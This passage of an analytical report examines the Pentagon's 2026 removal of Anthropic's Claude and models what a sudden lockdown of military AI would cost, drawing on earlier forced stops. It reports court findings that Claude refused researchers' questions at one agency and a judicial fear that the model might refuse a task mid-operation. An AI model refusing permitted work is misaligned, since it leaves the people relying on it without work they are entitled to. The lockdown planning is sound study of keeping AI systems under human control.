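Hegseth based the formal designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under military procurement law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim" and finds that the government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising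 it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* adds that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology. That proposal is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company would sabotage the technology.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act by two votes to one. The law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile motive, but the dissenting judge disagreed. The law firm Steptoe's note *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate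 its terms of use. The majority considered it reasonable to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he expected it to agree to a rehearing. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts while civilian agencies buy more of it. Anthropic announced a 40 per cent discount for those agencies on 27 October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

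Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems. In the D.C. case, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court instead cited Anthropic's control over training and the updates it could in theory send. It took seriously the danger that the model itself might refuse a task. If the model refused during an operation, the unit using it would face a small shutdown without warning.

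### How the deadline moved

Hegseth's six months would have run out on 27 August. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then set two later dates, according to memos described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Date for completing the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
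| 6 March | Davies orders removal within 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies issues a nearly identical memo, with a new 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory notifies its contractors | 1 September, for those contractors |
| 10 September | A senior official says that about 90 per cent has moved | End of September |
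| 5 October | The Pentagon says that it has stopped using Anthropic's products | |

The March memo told commanders to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. This order of priority doesn't show that Claude was running in any nuclear system. Davies would consider exemptions only for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative", and a unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The systems due for removal first were therefore also among the strongest candidates for an exemption. A commander in a lockdown might have minutes to resolve such cases, rather than the months the Pentagon had.

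Davies also kept the decision on every exemption for herself, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Alper's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quoted Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, who expected "a flurry of waiver requests". Having one person decide them all can work over 180 days but not in an emergency. If 40 units applied and she decided two cases a day, the last unit would wait 20 working days. A lockdown's list of exceptions has to be written before the order is issued. There seems to be no public count of the exemptions Davies granted.

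### Did the Pentagon finish?

Officially, the Pentagon has completed the removal. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven, the platform for intelligence and targeting, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson gave the trade press the same statement. If the statement is literally true, any exemptions have ended too.

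Michael didn't say whether his 90 per cent referred to systems, users or requests, and the last tenth may have been the hardest part. The BBC's sources, who include contractors and former defence officials, said that the department was still using Claude in the week before 5 October, including in operations against Iran. Several also said that Claude was embedded in Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. This is difficult to reconcile with Michael's account of Maven.

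Both accounts could be right if commands switched at different times. A Marine Corps colonel told the defence publisher Janes on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven, while other forces were using it in the war. Maven might also have kept Claude available alongside the newer models after the official move. Headquarters would have the same difficulty in a lockdown if it relied on a percentage from each command, so it would do better to check the model servers' logs for requests that still receive answers.

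### Why it took seven months

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, engineers can swap one AI model for another on a classified network in minutes. Nearly all of the seven months therefore went to other work.

Staff first had to find out where Claude was being used. Nobody at headquarters knew how much the Pentagon's commands used Anthropic's products, so in February the Pentagon was asking them. Claude also ran inside other vendors' products, where users might not notice it. Turner told Reuters that contractors might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. A lockdown would not require searching for that code, which is harmless if it doesn't call a model.

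The order then passed slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force's version was less than a page long, but it came out seven weeks after the April memo. By the time the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors in July, 98 of the 180 days had passed. Contractors who had not heard of the ban before had 23 days to report every use of Claude and 54 days to remove it, although the laboratory seems to have told some contractors earlier.

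Contractors also had to certify that they had complied. They didn't have to remove Claude or certify its removal until a contracting officer told them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). A secretary's public announcement therefore does little to stop the use of an AI in a contractor's own systems. For a lockdown, the Pentagon would need contract clauses that already oblige the company to act on an emergency order, and someone at the company to receive that order.

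Replacing the model also meant rebuilding and testing what people had built around it. Maven used prompts and workflows that its developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Prompts that work reliably with one model may not with another, so staff have to recheck each workflow. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

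The chief executive of one contractor estimated that recertifying systems with new models could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). The Pentagon finished in seven months, so either he was too pessimistic or officials accepted less testing. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) gives some reason to suspect less testing. It argues that the department's capacity to evaluate models did not keep up when the number of vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May.

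Users caused some of the delay. According to Air Force Times, staff and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives. Some stalled, and others prepared to return to it once the dispute was over. That was reasonable while a judge might still have ordered the Pentagon to undo the removal. People would have less reason to stall in an obvious emergency, though anyone who suspected a false alarm might still do so.

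### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift intelligence reports and find patterns and relevant information faster than an analyst could. According to the BBC's sources, data from satellite images and drone footage went into Claude and other models to identify possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

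Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking the majority. But 13,000 strikes in 38 days is an average of about 340 a day, so either the early pace was much higher or "the majority" is too strong. These numbers also don't show how many targets officers would have found without Claude. Montgomery said AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis, which suggests a sudden stop would have cut the pace sharply, at least at first.

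Nobody in authority proposed a sudden stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in late March, with the removal order in force, US forces were using Claude extensively in the war, and some federal leaders privately wanted to keep it for warfighting and cyber defence. Amodei said he didn't want troops to lose important tools during major combat. Yet Davies had warned in her memo that adversaries might exploit vulnerabilities, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". Under the decision rule for triggers, the Pentagon acted as though the danger was too unlikely or too distant to justify the harm of stopping at once.

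The war also influenced the courts. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same conflict was a reason for commanders to delay carrying out the ban.

### One model or several

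Michael has said that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of any dispute with the supplier, because any model may fall behind its rivals. In March, according to Fortune (2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while other AI companies had done less to send engineers to work alongside customers. He wanted every major model on the same terms, saying, "I need redundancy." In a press statement that month, Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor, said it expected minimal effects from the ban because none of its work depended on a single vendor. This was only a forecast, but it fits Michael's argument.

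Accounts of the replacements differ. Michael said in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He was in charge of the change, and there seems to be no published comparison to check his claims against. At the same conference, another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That official was complaining mainly about the unclassified portal GenAI.mil, which could not connect the models to other software or to an inbox, so the remark is weak evidence of how well the new models work in Maven.

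Having several models protects a unit against the loss of one vendor, but not against a lockdown that stops them all. A planning cell that can switch from Claude to ChatGPT in an hour would still lose both under such an order. If a fault is confined to one model family, having several lets headquarters stop that family and leave the others running.

### From a phase-out to a sudden stop

Replacing Claude took seven months. Replacement time matters in a lockdown because it affects the exposure window, the time from the first halt until capability is back to the level the mission needs. In the phase-out, a unit could keep using Claude until its replacement was ready, so many units may have had no exposure.

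Suppose a unit needs T days to choose, test and learn a replacement, and gets N days' notice. If it starts at once, its exposure window is T − N days, or zero if N is greater than T. If the replacement takes 150 days, 180 days' notice leaves no gap and 60 days' notice leaves a gap of 90 days. A lockdown gives no notice, so the gap is the full 150 days unless the unit can meet its needs another way.

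The public evidence supports only a rough estimate of T. Before the order, Defense One's sources expected replacement to take three months or longer. It actually took 220 days, but that figure includes the slowest users in the department, and many others must have moved sooner. An emergency would also remove some causes of delay, since officials could waive paperwork and few people would wait for a court to reverse the order.

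A lockdown caused by doubts about AI in general would be worse than Hegseth's order, which left every other vendor's models available. There would be nothing to install until somebody had cleared at least one model as safe. If no replacement is ready, a gap of weeks or months seems plausible for a system as deeply embedded as Claude was in Maven. If a tested alternative is already on the same network and the lockdown order exempts it, the gap could last only the few minutes it takes to switch.

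## What does a sudden stop cost the operations that depend on the systems?

Work keeps arriving while a system is off, so a unit is still behind when the system comes back. Suppose an AI system receives 100 tasks an hour and the staff can handle only 30 an hour without it. In a 12-hour stop, 1,200 tasks arrive and the staff finish 360, which leaves a backlog of 840. The restored system can handle 150 an hour, but 100 of those are new arrivals, so the backlog shrinks by 50 an hour and takes almost 17 hours to clear. If the mission depends on up-to-date work, it is exposed for nearly 29 hours from the start of the stop.

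If A tasks arrive each hour and staff alone can handle M of them, a stop of T hours leaves a backlog of (A − M) × T tasks. If the restored system can handle R tasks an hour, clearing the backlog takes (A − M) × T / (R − A) hours. This time depends heavily on R − A, the spare capacity after the restart.

| Restored system handles | Time to clear 840 tasks |
|---|---|
| 110 an hour | 84 hours |
| 125 an hour | 34 hours |
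| 150 an hour | 17 hours |
| 200 an hour | 8 hours |

A system that can handle only the normal 100 tasks an hour never catches up. If the staff keep working by hand after the restart, their 30 tasks an hour cut the clearing time in the 150-an-hour case from 17 hours to between 10 and 11. Some of that gain disappears if somebody also has to enter the 360 tasks done by hand into the restored system.

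The harm grows faster than the length of the stop. A 24-hour stop produces twice the backlog of a 12-hour stop, and that backlog takes twice as long to clear, so tasks' total waiting time rises fourfold, from about 12,000 task-hours to about 48,000.

### Work that waits and work that is lost

A mechanic can still carry out a maintenance order that arrives 17 hours late. But a missile warning delayed that long is worthless, as is the position of a truck that has since driven away, and restoring the system doesn't make either useful again.

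How much of this work staff lose depends on the order in which they take the tasks. Suppose 20 of the 100 tasks arriving each hour are warnings that are useless after an hour, and the other 80 are maintenance orders. If staff take everything in order of arrival, then within half an hour of the stop the wait exceeds an hour, and every new warning expires before it is handled. This continues until almost 14 hours after the restart. About 500 warnings expire, more than half of them after the restart.

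If the staff always take warnings first, they can handle all 20 each hour and still complete 10 maintenance orders. No warning expires, and the backlog at the end of the stop is still 840 tasks, all of them maintenance. Putting warnings first takes no extra time, provided that the staff can tell a warning from a maintenance order without opening it, which again requires somebody to have labelled the work beforehand.

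Rules about priorities don't help if warnings arrive faster than people can read them. With 50 warnings and 50 maintenance orders an hour, the staff can read only 30 of the warnings, so 20 expire every hour, or 240 over the 12-hour stop. The backlog doesn't include expired warnings, so it is only 600 maintenance orders. A headquarters that judged the damage by the backlog alone would think this stop less harmful than the one that lost no warnings.

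### Thumb drives and email

The US military has twice stopped the use of a tool that thousands of its people relied on every day, though neither tool was AI. In the first case, in 2008, a worm called Agent.btz spread through military computers on removable drives. On 14 November US Strategic Command announced a ban on thumb drives and all other removable storage, according to Nextgov's *Defense bans use of removable storage devices* (2008). The Army also barred its people from plugging in external hard drives and digital cameras.

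The ban on drives was deliberate, and it was hardest on people who had few other ways to move files. Soldiers in remote areas had been carrying files between computers on drives because their network connections were unreliable, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FCW Insider* (2008). An office in Washington with a fast network could presumably send the same files another way. A 2011 Washington Post account, quoted by the blog emptywheel, describes a backlash among officers in the field, many of whom used the drives to download combat imagery or share after-action reports.

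Strategic Command first eased the ban on 12 February 2010, 15 months after it began. *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010) reported that computer users had found other ways to move their data in the meantime. Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, the command's deputy commander, said that people had trained themselves to do so effectively, and that some units might decide not to go back to the drives. The Army kept its own ban for the time being, and so did the Air Force, according to *Flash media ban still in effect, cyber defense group softens mission impact* (Ferrero).

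Mauney's remark suggests that the ban eventually caused many units little difficulty. It doesn't show how much difficulty the ban caused in the first weeks, before people had found workarounds. In the backlog example, M rises during the stop as staff learn. If they learn to handle 60 tasks an hour instead of 30 after the first six hours, the backlog is 660 instead of 840.

The second case was the shutdown of the Joint Staff's unclassified email in the summer of 2015. The Joint Staff works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US officer, who was then General Martin Dempsey. He later told CBS News that hackers had taken over the system within an hour, along with his credentials and those of hundreds of other senior officers. CBS News' *Russian hack almost brought the U.S. military to its knees* reports that the only way to stop the attack was to take the network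 down. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV (2015), a Pentagon spokeswoman said that the department, not the attackers, had taken the network offline.

About 4,000 people lost their email for 16 days. According to SC Magazine's *Joint Chiefs of Staff’s email system back online after phishing hack*, the system was down from 25 July until a Monday in August, which The Washington Times (2015) dates to 10 August. Early reports of 10 or 11 days appeared while the system was still down. On 5 August, officials still hoped to have the network back the next day, according to WTKR's *New and different vulnerability exploited in Joint Staff email hack* (2015).

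In the meantime the Joint Staff worked on a separate, classified system, Youssef reported in *Pentagon Hack 'Most Sophisticated' Ever*. Military personnel often use both a classified and an unclassified system, so many of the 4,000 probably already had an account on the classified one and knew how to use it. They would still have needed the telephone, or something like it, to reach contractors or foreign colleagues without access to the classified network.

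Accounts of the damage differ. A Pentagon spokesman, Captain Jeff Davis, said at the time that the attack had not threatened military operations because it affected only the unclassified network. According to the CBS headline, it almost brought the military to its knees. The details fit Davis's version better, although he had a reason to play down the harm. The staff had a working substitute, and CBS itself reported that the unclassified network held nothing of real intelligence value. Dempsey was alarmed mainly by how fast the attack was moving.

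Other government stops have been much shorter. In 2016 the Pentagon blocked private webmail for about 48 hours, starting on a Thursday night, because of a phishing campaign (Nextgov, *Pentagon Cut Off Access to Personal Email to Fight Malicious Messages*, 2016). The State Department began a planned shutdown of parts of its unclassified network on a Friday in March 2015. It expected to finish over the weekend but took until Tuesday (Lee, *State Dept unclassified computer network back online*, 2015).

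A planned stop can begin when little work is coming in, but whoever orders an emergency lockdown can't wait for a quiet period. If only 40 tasks an hour arrived in the example instead of 100, a 12-hour stop would leave a backlog of 120 tasks instead of 840, and the restored system could clear it in about an hour.

### Three services without their Ospreys

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. On 29 November 2023 one crashed off Japan, killing eight airmen. Investigators suspected a component had failed, and the Pentagon grounded every Osprey on 6 December. NAVAIR (2024), the command that clears naval aircraft to fly, lifted the grounding on 8 March 2024, after 93 days. Three services fly the Osprey, so the grounding shows how much the disruption from one order depends on each user's alternatives. The Marine Corps has about four in five of the aircraft, judging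 by GAO's June 2025 count of 348 for the Marines, 52 for the Air Force and 29 for the Navy.

The Navy uses its Ospreys to carry people and urgent cargo to aircraft carriers. When they were grounded after a crash, it fell back on the C-2 Greyhound, a propeller plane that had done the same job for decades. According to *Navy Greyhound Aircraft, Slated for Retirement, Are Now Filling Vital Role* (2024), one squadron of 15 planes remained. The Navy had stopped training new pilots for them and was starting to cut purchases of parts. It planned to retire the planes by 2026, so it might have had none left if the crash had happened three years later. Vice Admiral Daniel Cheever, the Navy's top aviation officer, said it was lucky to have them. After more than two months, he reported "limited operational impact", but he expected significant effects if the grounding went on.

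The Marines also had substitutes, though none was designed for quite the same job. According to *During Osprey Stand-Down, Some Forward Units Are Limiting Their Use in Operations* (2023), they used CH-53E and UH-1Y helicopters and KC-130J transport planes, and listed Army and Navy helicopters as further options. But Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, told Task & Purpose that the Marines had very few UH-1Ys and that Army helicopters don't operate from ships. Most of the work therefore fell to the CH-53E, which he described as "one large, aging platform".

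The 31st Marine Expeditionary Unit, a quick-response force in the Pacific, lost the use of 11 Ospreys when they were grounded two days into a large exercise. It went ahead with the capture of an airfield, using four CH-53Es and seven light attack helicopters. Its commander, Colonel Matthew Danner, said he could still move the same number of people and things but would struggle to do so for five days in a row, according to Military Times' *How the Osprey grounding affected a Marine unit in the Indo-Pacific* (2024). The fallback was adequate only for a short operation, presumably because fewer aircraft and crews had to do the same work. M therefore falls during the stop, the reverse of what happened after the ban on thumb drives.

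A sister unit, the 26th, was at sea in the eastern Mediterranean during the war in Gaza. Before the grounding, its Ospreys had helped move more than 5,600 passengers in about five months, according to the 26th Marine Expeditionary Unit (2024). The assistant commandant of the Marine Corps admitted to an "operational gap" there. In a crisis, the unit could have flown its Ospreys anyway with a three-star general's permission. Marines in Africa did fly theirs from mid-January, under a similar exception. Nobody had yet fixed the fault, so using the exception meant accepting the danger of flying to avoid the danger of going without the aircraft.

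Air Force special operations revealed the least. Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, who led the command, said it had "leveraged other joint force capabilities", but he wouldn't name the aircraft. Defense One's *Air Force weighs future of Osprey as months-long grounding continues* (2024) points out that the CH-53 and the CH-47 can lift similar loads. Neither is as fast as an Osprey, so the command may have cancelled some long-range missions. Those would be lost work, and a command has little reason to publish a list of them.

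Operations remained disrupted after the grounding ended. Danner had predicted in January that his crews would be "back at 100%" within a couple of days of permission to fly. In March the Marine Corps set out a slower plan for its 17 squadrons, starting with basic flying practice. It expected some to return to operations only in late spring or early summer (U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Returns MV-22 to Flight Status* (2024)). For those squadrons the exposure window was about six months, roughly twice as long as the grounding. Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC to Resume CV-22 Flight Operations* also allowed several months for retraining.

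Danner may have been right about his own unit a month into the grounding. Crews had used simulators throughout, but two more months without normal flying evidently left many of them too out of practice to fly missions. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* notes that the aircraft also returned under a new restriction to stay within 30 minutes of a landing site, which still applied to the Navy and Air Force in 2025.

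### Why Delta took longest after CrowdStrike's update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, sent out a faulty update to its Windows software. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. This accidental stop disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines across the world, and some airlines wrote out boarding passes by hand. Many of the computers couldn't restart properly, so they couldn't receive the repair over the network and somebody had to go to each one.

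Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It put the number of affected passengers at 1.3 million and its loss at about $500 million. American Airlines, which received the same update, was close to normal within a day or two, and United soon after. Delta's chief executive said his staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. The resets alone don't account for five days. If each took 15 minutes, 500 technicians could have finished in 20 hours.

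The slowest part was the software that tracks where Delta's crews are and assigns them to flights. Delta said one of these tools couldn't keep up with the number of changes after the shutdown. Neither Delta nor Microsoft disputes that crew tracking held the airline back, but they disagree about whose fault that was. Microsoft's lawyers argued that Delta had modernised its computers less than its rivals, and that the crew system probably didn't run on Windows. Delta rejected this, and both sides were preparing for a lawsuit.

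Crew tracking is hard to restart because the backlog creates more work. A cancelled flight leaves its pilots in the wrong city, so their next flight needs pilots from somewhere else. Suppose that in the backlog example, every 100 waiting tasks create 5 new ones an hour after the restart. With 840 tasks waiting, 42 extra tasks arrive each hour, and the backlog shrinks by only 8 an hour at first instead of 50. Clearing it takes about 37 hours instead of 17.

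Once more than 1,000 tasks are waiting, new work arrives faster than the restored system can process it, so the backlog grows indefinitely. A stop of a little over 14 hours is enough to reach that point. Two airlines with the same software could therefore have stops that differ by only a few hours, and one would recover the next day while the other's backlog kept growing. The second airline could recover only by adding capacity or discarding work, for example by cancelling thousands of flights.

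Delays also spread through military air plans. A late tanker aircraft delays the fighters that need its fuel, and they then miss their places in the next day's schedule. A headquarters restarting its planning system may do better to cancel a whole day's plan and start again than to work through what is left of it.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, about a third of the city lost power. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers and put out the traffic lights at major intersections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. This is the only one of the cases in which the stranded machines were AI systems.

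The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and most of the time they did. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation before it goes ahead. The blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The loss of cellular networks in the power cut, reported in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), probably made the problem worse.

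Such a queue builds up quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally get 300. A blackout raises that to 1,200. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a request now will wait another half an hour. The staff had twice the capacity they needed on an ordinary day, but that was enough only if the requests came at different times. After a lockdown order, every drone crew and watch officer with an unusual case would likewise call headquarters in the same few minutes.

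Each car's stop was reasonable on its own, but together the cars blocked the road. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his home, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a company whose software and remote staff treat every car as a separate case.

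A stop response that is safe for each member of a fleet can be unsafe when they all carry it out together. Suppose 12 drones receive a stop order, and each flies home to the same landing strip, which can take one every 3 minutes. If each has 25 minutes of battery left, eight land safely and four come down somewhere else. Returning home is a sound response for a single drone, but the designers also needed to consider how many would do it at the same time.

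The stalls were accidental, but Waymo then chose to stop the whole service. It announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. and said on Sunday afternoon that the fleet was back on the road, according to Mission Local (2025). It told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive). Waymo says most passengers finished their trips. The rest, and anyone else who wanted a ride that night, could turn to human drivers, and police officers directed traffic at the dark intersections. The city had enough drivers and officers because Waymo's cars were a small part of its traffic. If most of the city's cars had been driverless, far more people would have needed a human driver, with far fewer available.

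### Quick and slow recoveries

The length of the original problem is a poor guide to how long the disruption will last.

| Case | Chosen or accidental | Length of the stop | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable drives, 2008 | Chosen | 15 months until the first easing | Army and Air Force bans lasted longer |
| Joint Staff email, 2015 | Chosen | 16 days | Apparently when the network came back |
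| V-22, 2023–24 | Chosen | 93 days | About six months for the slowest Marine squadrons |
| Delta, 2024 | Accidental | Faulty update live for 78 minutes | After five days of cancellations |
| Waymo, 2025 | Accidental stalls, then a chosen suspension | Less than a day | The next afternoon |

The deliberate stops lasted longer than the accidental ones. Five well-known cases are too few to prove a pattern, but there is a good reason to expect one. A system that fails by accident returns as soon as it works, because everyone wants it back, while a system stopped on purpose may work but stays off until somebody accepts that the danger has passed. Planners who estimate the length of a lockdown from past outages of the same systems will probably underestimate it.

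Of the deliberate stops, the email shutdown was the least disruptive, because people moved to a second system that many of them already used. The Navy was nearly as well placed, since it still had active Greyhound crews. The Marines had to spread the work among aircraft that were already busy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and tested changeover procedures can reduce the disruption from stopping an AI system.

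Two of these fallbacks might not work under a lockdown. The Osprey order left every other aircraft flying, and Uber's drivers could still work during the blackout. A lockdown might also stop a unit's substitute, and many units would need the same few analysts, drivers and radio operators at once. If four headquarters plan to borrow the same ten analysts, each one's plan will still look complete when read on its own.

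The harm from a sudden stop depends as much on how the systems are restored as on what replaces them. Staff can restart a central model server once for all its users, so an AI service could return faster than Delta's servers did. But they may have to visit each laptop and vehicle in the field. People also lose their skills at different rates. An analyst returning to an AI tool after a week has probably forgotten nothing, but an Osprey pilot needs weeks of practice after three months without flying.

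A unit that switches its system off for a day to check how dependent it has become can also use the trial to estimate M. It can then estimate R by restarting the system with a day's work waiting. But one day may be too short. Danner's Marines took their airfield without Ospreys and would have passed a one-day trial, but the trouble he expected would have come over five days. A unit that may have to work without AI for a week therefore needs to practise for about that long.

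## What weakness does a shutdown open to an enemy?

Even a unit that has trained to work without AI for a week is weaker during that week, and an enemy may attack before it recovers. This exposure window has four phases. The first is the halt, when systems stop and capability drops. The second is confusion, while people find out what they have lost and who is still working. The third is the fallback, when they work steadily by manual or simpler automated means. The fourth is the restart, when the systems come back. In practice the phases overlap. For example, a drone crew may have settled into its fallback while a supply office is still asking what happened.

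Suppose a headquarters needs to track 100 aircraft at once, and a shutdown at hour 0 cuts its capability to 30 per cent of that need. As staff organise themselves, capability climbs evenly to 60 per cent over four hours, then stays there until the systems return in full at hour 12. Capability averages 45 per cent in the first four hours, so the shortfall is 0.55 × 4, or 2.2 hours. Over the next eight hours it is 0.40 × 8, or 3.2 hours. The total of 5.4 hours is equivalent to having no tracking capability for that long. If capability instead took three hours after hour 12 to climb evenly from 60 to 100 per cent, the total would be 6 hours.

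This total is a fair measure of lost work, but an enemy cares more about how weak the headquarters is when the attack comes. Suppose an attack can succeed only while capability is below 50 per cent, which it is for the first 2 hours and 40 minutes. An enemy who notices the lockdown after an hour and needs four hours to launch an attack arrives too late, at hour 5, but one who knew about it beforehand can attack in the first minute, when capability is 30 per cent.

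Training therefore protects a unit more than the total shortfall suggests. If staff reach 60 per cent in one hour instead of four, the total shortfall falls only from 5.4 hours to 4.95, but the time below 50 per cent falls from 2 hours and 40 minutes to 40 minutes. Ending the lockdown two hours sooner would cut the total shortfall by more (0.8 hours) but would not shorten the dangerous period at the start.

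### Patriot launchers on standby

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army partly stopped an automated weapon after a fatal mistake, and the way it did so contributed to another fatal mistake. The weapon was the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft and, in automatic mode, fires unless an operator intervenes. Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi radar-homing missile, according to a British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004).

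Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades and studied the shootdowns for the Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units then put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot.

In early April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries under that headquarters were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

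The report of the standby order comes from Hawley. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, confirms in its public summary that Patriots fired on two friendly aircraft, one misidentified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. It also describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic". The summary doesn't give the launchers' status, but the full report, which is classified, may do so.

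Standby blocked only the last step before harm, and everything before that step kept running. The software could still decide to fire, so the order to lift standby was in effect an order to shoot. Commanders could have made standby safer by also switching the software to semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot. But Hawley explains that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for that mode, and Iraq was firing real ones. Whoever lifts a hold during a lockdown needs to know what the systems behind it will do immediately afterwards.

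Rare errors mattered so much because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board reports that in 30 days, the Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The system that aircraft used to identify themselves worked badly, and a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with a weak link even to its own headquarters. In a third incident, a US fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. Fox News reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter before the attack.

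The operators' skills were also weaker than the plan assumed. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened the other skills operators needed to follow all the aircraft in the area. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, likewise attributes the Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in software procurement and development.

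Nothing suggests that Iraq knew about the standby order or tried to exploit it. The case is evidence that a force can harm itself in the period after such an order, while its people are working under an arrangement only a few days old.

### Russian units without Starlink

The best recent evidence of an enemy exploiting a sudden shutdown involves a satellite link, not AI. Russian units in Ukraine had obtained Starlink terminals through third countries. The units used the satellite internet service, which is run by the American company SpaceX, to coordinate troops, send drone video to command posts and steer attack drones.

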